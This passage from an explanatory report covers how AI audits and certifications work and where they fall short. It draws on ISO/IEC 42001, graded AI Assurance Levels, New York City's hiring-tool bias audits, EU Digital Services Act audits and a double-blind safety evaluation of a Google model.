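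The bank should settle this before testing starts. Its contract could let it correct factual errors and black out customers' data, while the auditor decides everything else. The contract should also say who may see the report, because a favourable opinion addressed only to the bank's board is of little use to a customer.

### What the conclusion covers

Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and concludes that nothing suggests the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state, though not with certainty, that the claim is correct in all material respects.

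A lender might claim that an employee reviews every refused loan. To give limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of lending, read the procedure and look at a few files. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor might draw 300 refusals at random and compare the review times with the system logs.

The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, whether good or bad. Readers cannot infer from it what the auditor examined. An accountancy firm could give reasonable assurance that the bank has a policy on customers in financial difficulty without anyone using the assistant. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that developers disclose, such as documentation, from evidence that auditors get by experimenting on the system themselves. An auditor can check processes mostly from disclosed evidence but needs experiments to support a claim about the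 system's behaviour.

Drafting the concluding sentence before signing the contract, with the results left blank, can help avoid a misunderstanding. "The bank has appropriate governance of its assistant" means the bank is buying a check of processes, whereas "in 1,000 scenarios that we wrote, version 4.2 broke the promise __ times" means it is buying a test.

### What an ISO certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate means that a certification body examined this system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that such an audit checks whether management processes exist, but not how well the staff involved understand them.

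ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. A certificate from a body that follows the standard deserves more trust than one from a body that doesn't, but both cover the management system.

Suppose the bank gets its certificate in March, and in April somebody changes the assistant's prompt so that it recommends loans to people in arrears. The bank may still have a proper procedure for approving changes, and the certificate may still be valid. But nobody would learn about these recommendations from the certificate, because the certifier never had to measure how often the assistant makes them.

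The certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act either, as the Commission has pointed out, and many of the Act's duties apply to particular systems anyway. If a supplier presents a certificate, the bank should first read its scope, which may cover only the supplier's consulting business or an office that has nothing to do with the assistant.

### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. These are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

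| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, full safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
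| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

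At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Both levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to catch a company that is lying. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

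The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the risk. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with far wider permissions is not. Strong security around the public product also achieves little if an intruder can copy the model from the training servers.

AAL-1 is the only level with a clear track record. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They admit that some other professions would not call such work an audit. A developer that advertises three weeks of API testing as "an independent audit" is therefore using the term loosely.

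AAL-2 does not seem to have become routine by the forecast date. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) still urged developers to start hosting evaluators who work inside the company, with the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments. The talks Reuters described in October were partly about the terms for such evaluators. One idea was for the developer's employees to watch them work. If the two sides are still negotiating those terms, an AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks optimistic, even if the technology is ready.

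A bank would not pay $1 million to audit a customer assistant, but it can adopt the practice of stating, next to the conclusion, how much the auditor accepted without checking.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them every year for race and sex bias, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

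impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law does not require any particular ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that tell applicants about the tool. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

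The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Each employer judges that for itself. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, but nobody can tell whether this made hiring there fairer.

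The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Withholding the audit may be cheaper, since Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

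*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier result because a single audit reports many ratios. Missing data was the bigger problem, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also scored 500 people whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450 ÷ 1,500 = 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool had advanced them all instead, the women's rate would be about 0.63, higher than the men's, and the men's ratio would be about 0.79. Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported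 ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence. The law allows invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results were unrelated to how the tool treats people.

Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The agency agreed to adopt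 most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.) New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

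The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they cannot decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. They choose and pay their own auditors, but an auditor may not have sold them related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result.

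The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, which had also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The auditors must reach reasonable assurance and grade compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative grade makes the overall opinion negative, and many of the first opinions were negative. The grades for individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinion, which is nearly useless for comparing platforms because one may have failed on the format of a transparency report and another on protecting children.

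Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would standardise the work and squeeze out more ambitious technical methods. A related criticism is that platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but there is no agreed standard for "effective", so an auditor can easily end up testing a platform against the platform's own benchmarks.

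The Digital Services Act requires publication, and if the opinion is not fully positive, the platform also has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or to justify not doing so.

### Why audits turn out weak

Whoever chooses the scope of an audit can decide much of its result. New York employers could conclude that their tools were not covered. The bank could commission an audit of its customer assistant and leave the loan tool unexamined. Its auditor should therefore receive a list of all the bank's AI systems and state in the report which ones nobody examined.

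Auditors can misapply even simple criteria. By definition, an impact ratio cannot be above 1, yet 54% of the New York audits contained one that was, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare with. A promise about debt leaves far more room for interpretation. The bank and the auditor should agree on definitions beforehand, but the auditor should also be free to add tests that the bank didn't think of.

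Poor access is harder to fix by agreement. Most New York employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data. The bank has the same problem with its assistant. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can. At a minimum, the report should describe the refusal on the same page as the opinion.

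An audit changes little if nobody has to act on it. New York's law requires an employer to publish a bad ratio but not to improve it. Attaching consequences is an obvious remedy, but the unpublished New York audits suggest that this can also lead employers to withhold findings. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, and sometimes to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. The bank could also assign each finding a named manager and a deadline, then pay the same auditor to retest.

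### Questions to put to any report

1. **Which version did the auditor test?** For the assistant, the answer should cover the model, the prompt, the filters and the documents it looks up. A date alone is not enough.
2. **Against what criteria?** Look for a written rule that could have produced a failure, and find out who wrote it.
3. **With what access?** An auditor who only read documents cannot report on behaviour.
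4. **How many tests?** The report should give failures as well as totals, because "extensive testing" could mean 20 questions.
5. **What did the auditor leave out?** This includes other systems, languages, groups of customers and missing data.
6. **Who paid, and who could change the text?** Ask about other business between the two parties as well.
7. **What changed afterwards?** A fix without a retest is only a promise.

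A test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from the answers. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the method. AVERI encrypted its questions, Google encrypted its model, and both were placed in a secure enclave on Google's side. Each party could approve the code in advance, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this "double-blind" because Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's parameters.

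The audit covered one small model, so a good result would not carry over to Google's larger ones. A customer should also ask whether the copy in the enclave was identical to the one Google sells. The criteria came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons. The test's main strength is that AVERI used AILuminate prompts that nobody had used before, so Google could not have trained the model on them. But safety tests like these do not check, for example, whether a bank's assistant quotes the right fee.

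The access protected both parties' secrets but was limited, because AVERI judged the model's answers without inspecting its internals. The bank should look in AVERI's own report for the number of prompts and unsafe answers to calculate the margin of error. The test did not cover products built on the model or Google's safety practices as a company. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in a local context, and the bank should read those results separately.

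The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says such donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but a reader should ask whether any of them work for Google and who paid for this test.

The last question is the most awkward for this design because Google can fix only the failures it learns about, but a full list of them would reveal the secret prompts. AVERI could instead describe the types of failure, let Google make its changes, and test the new version on unused prompts.
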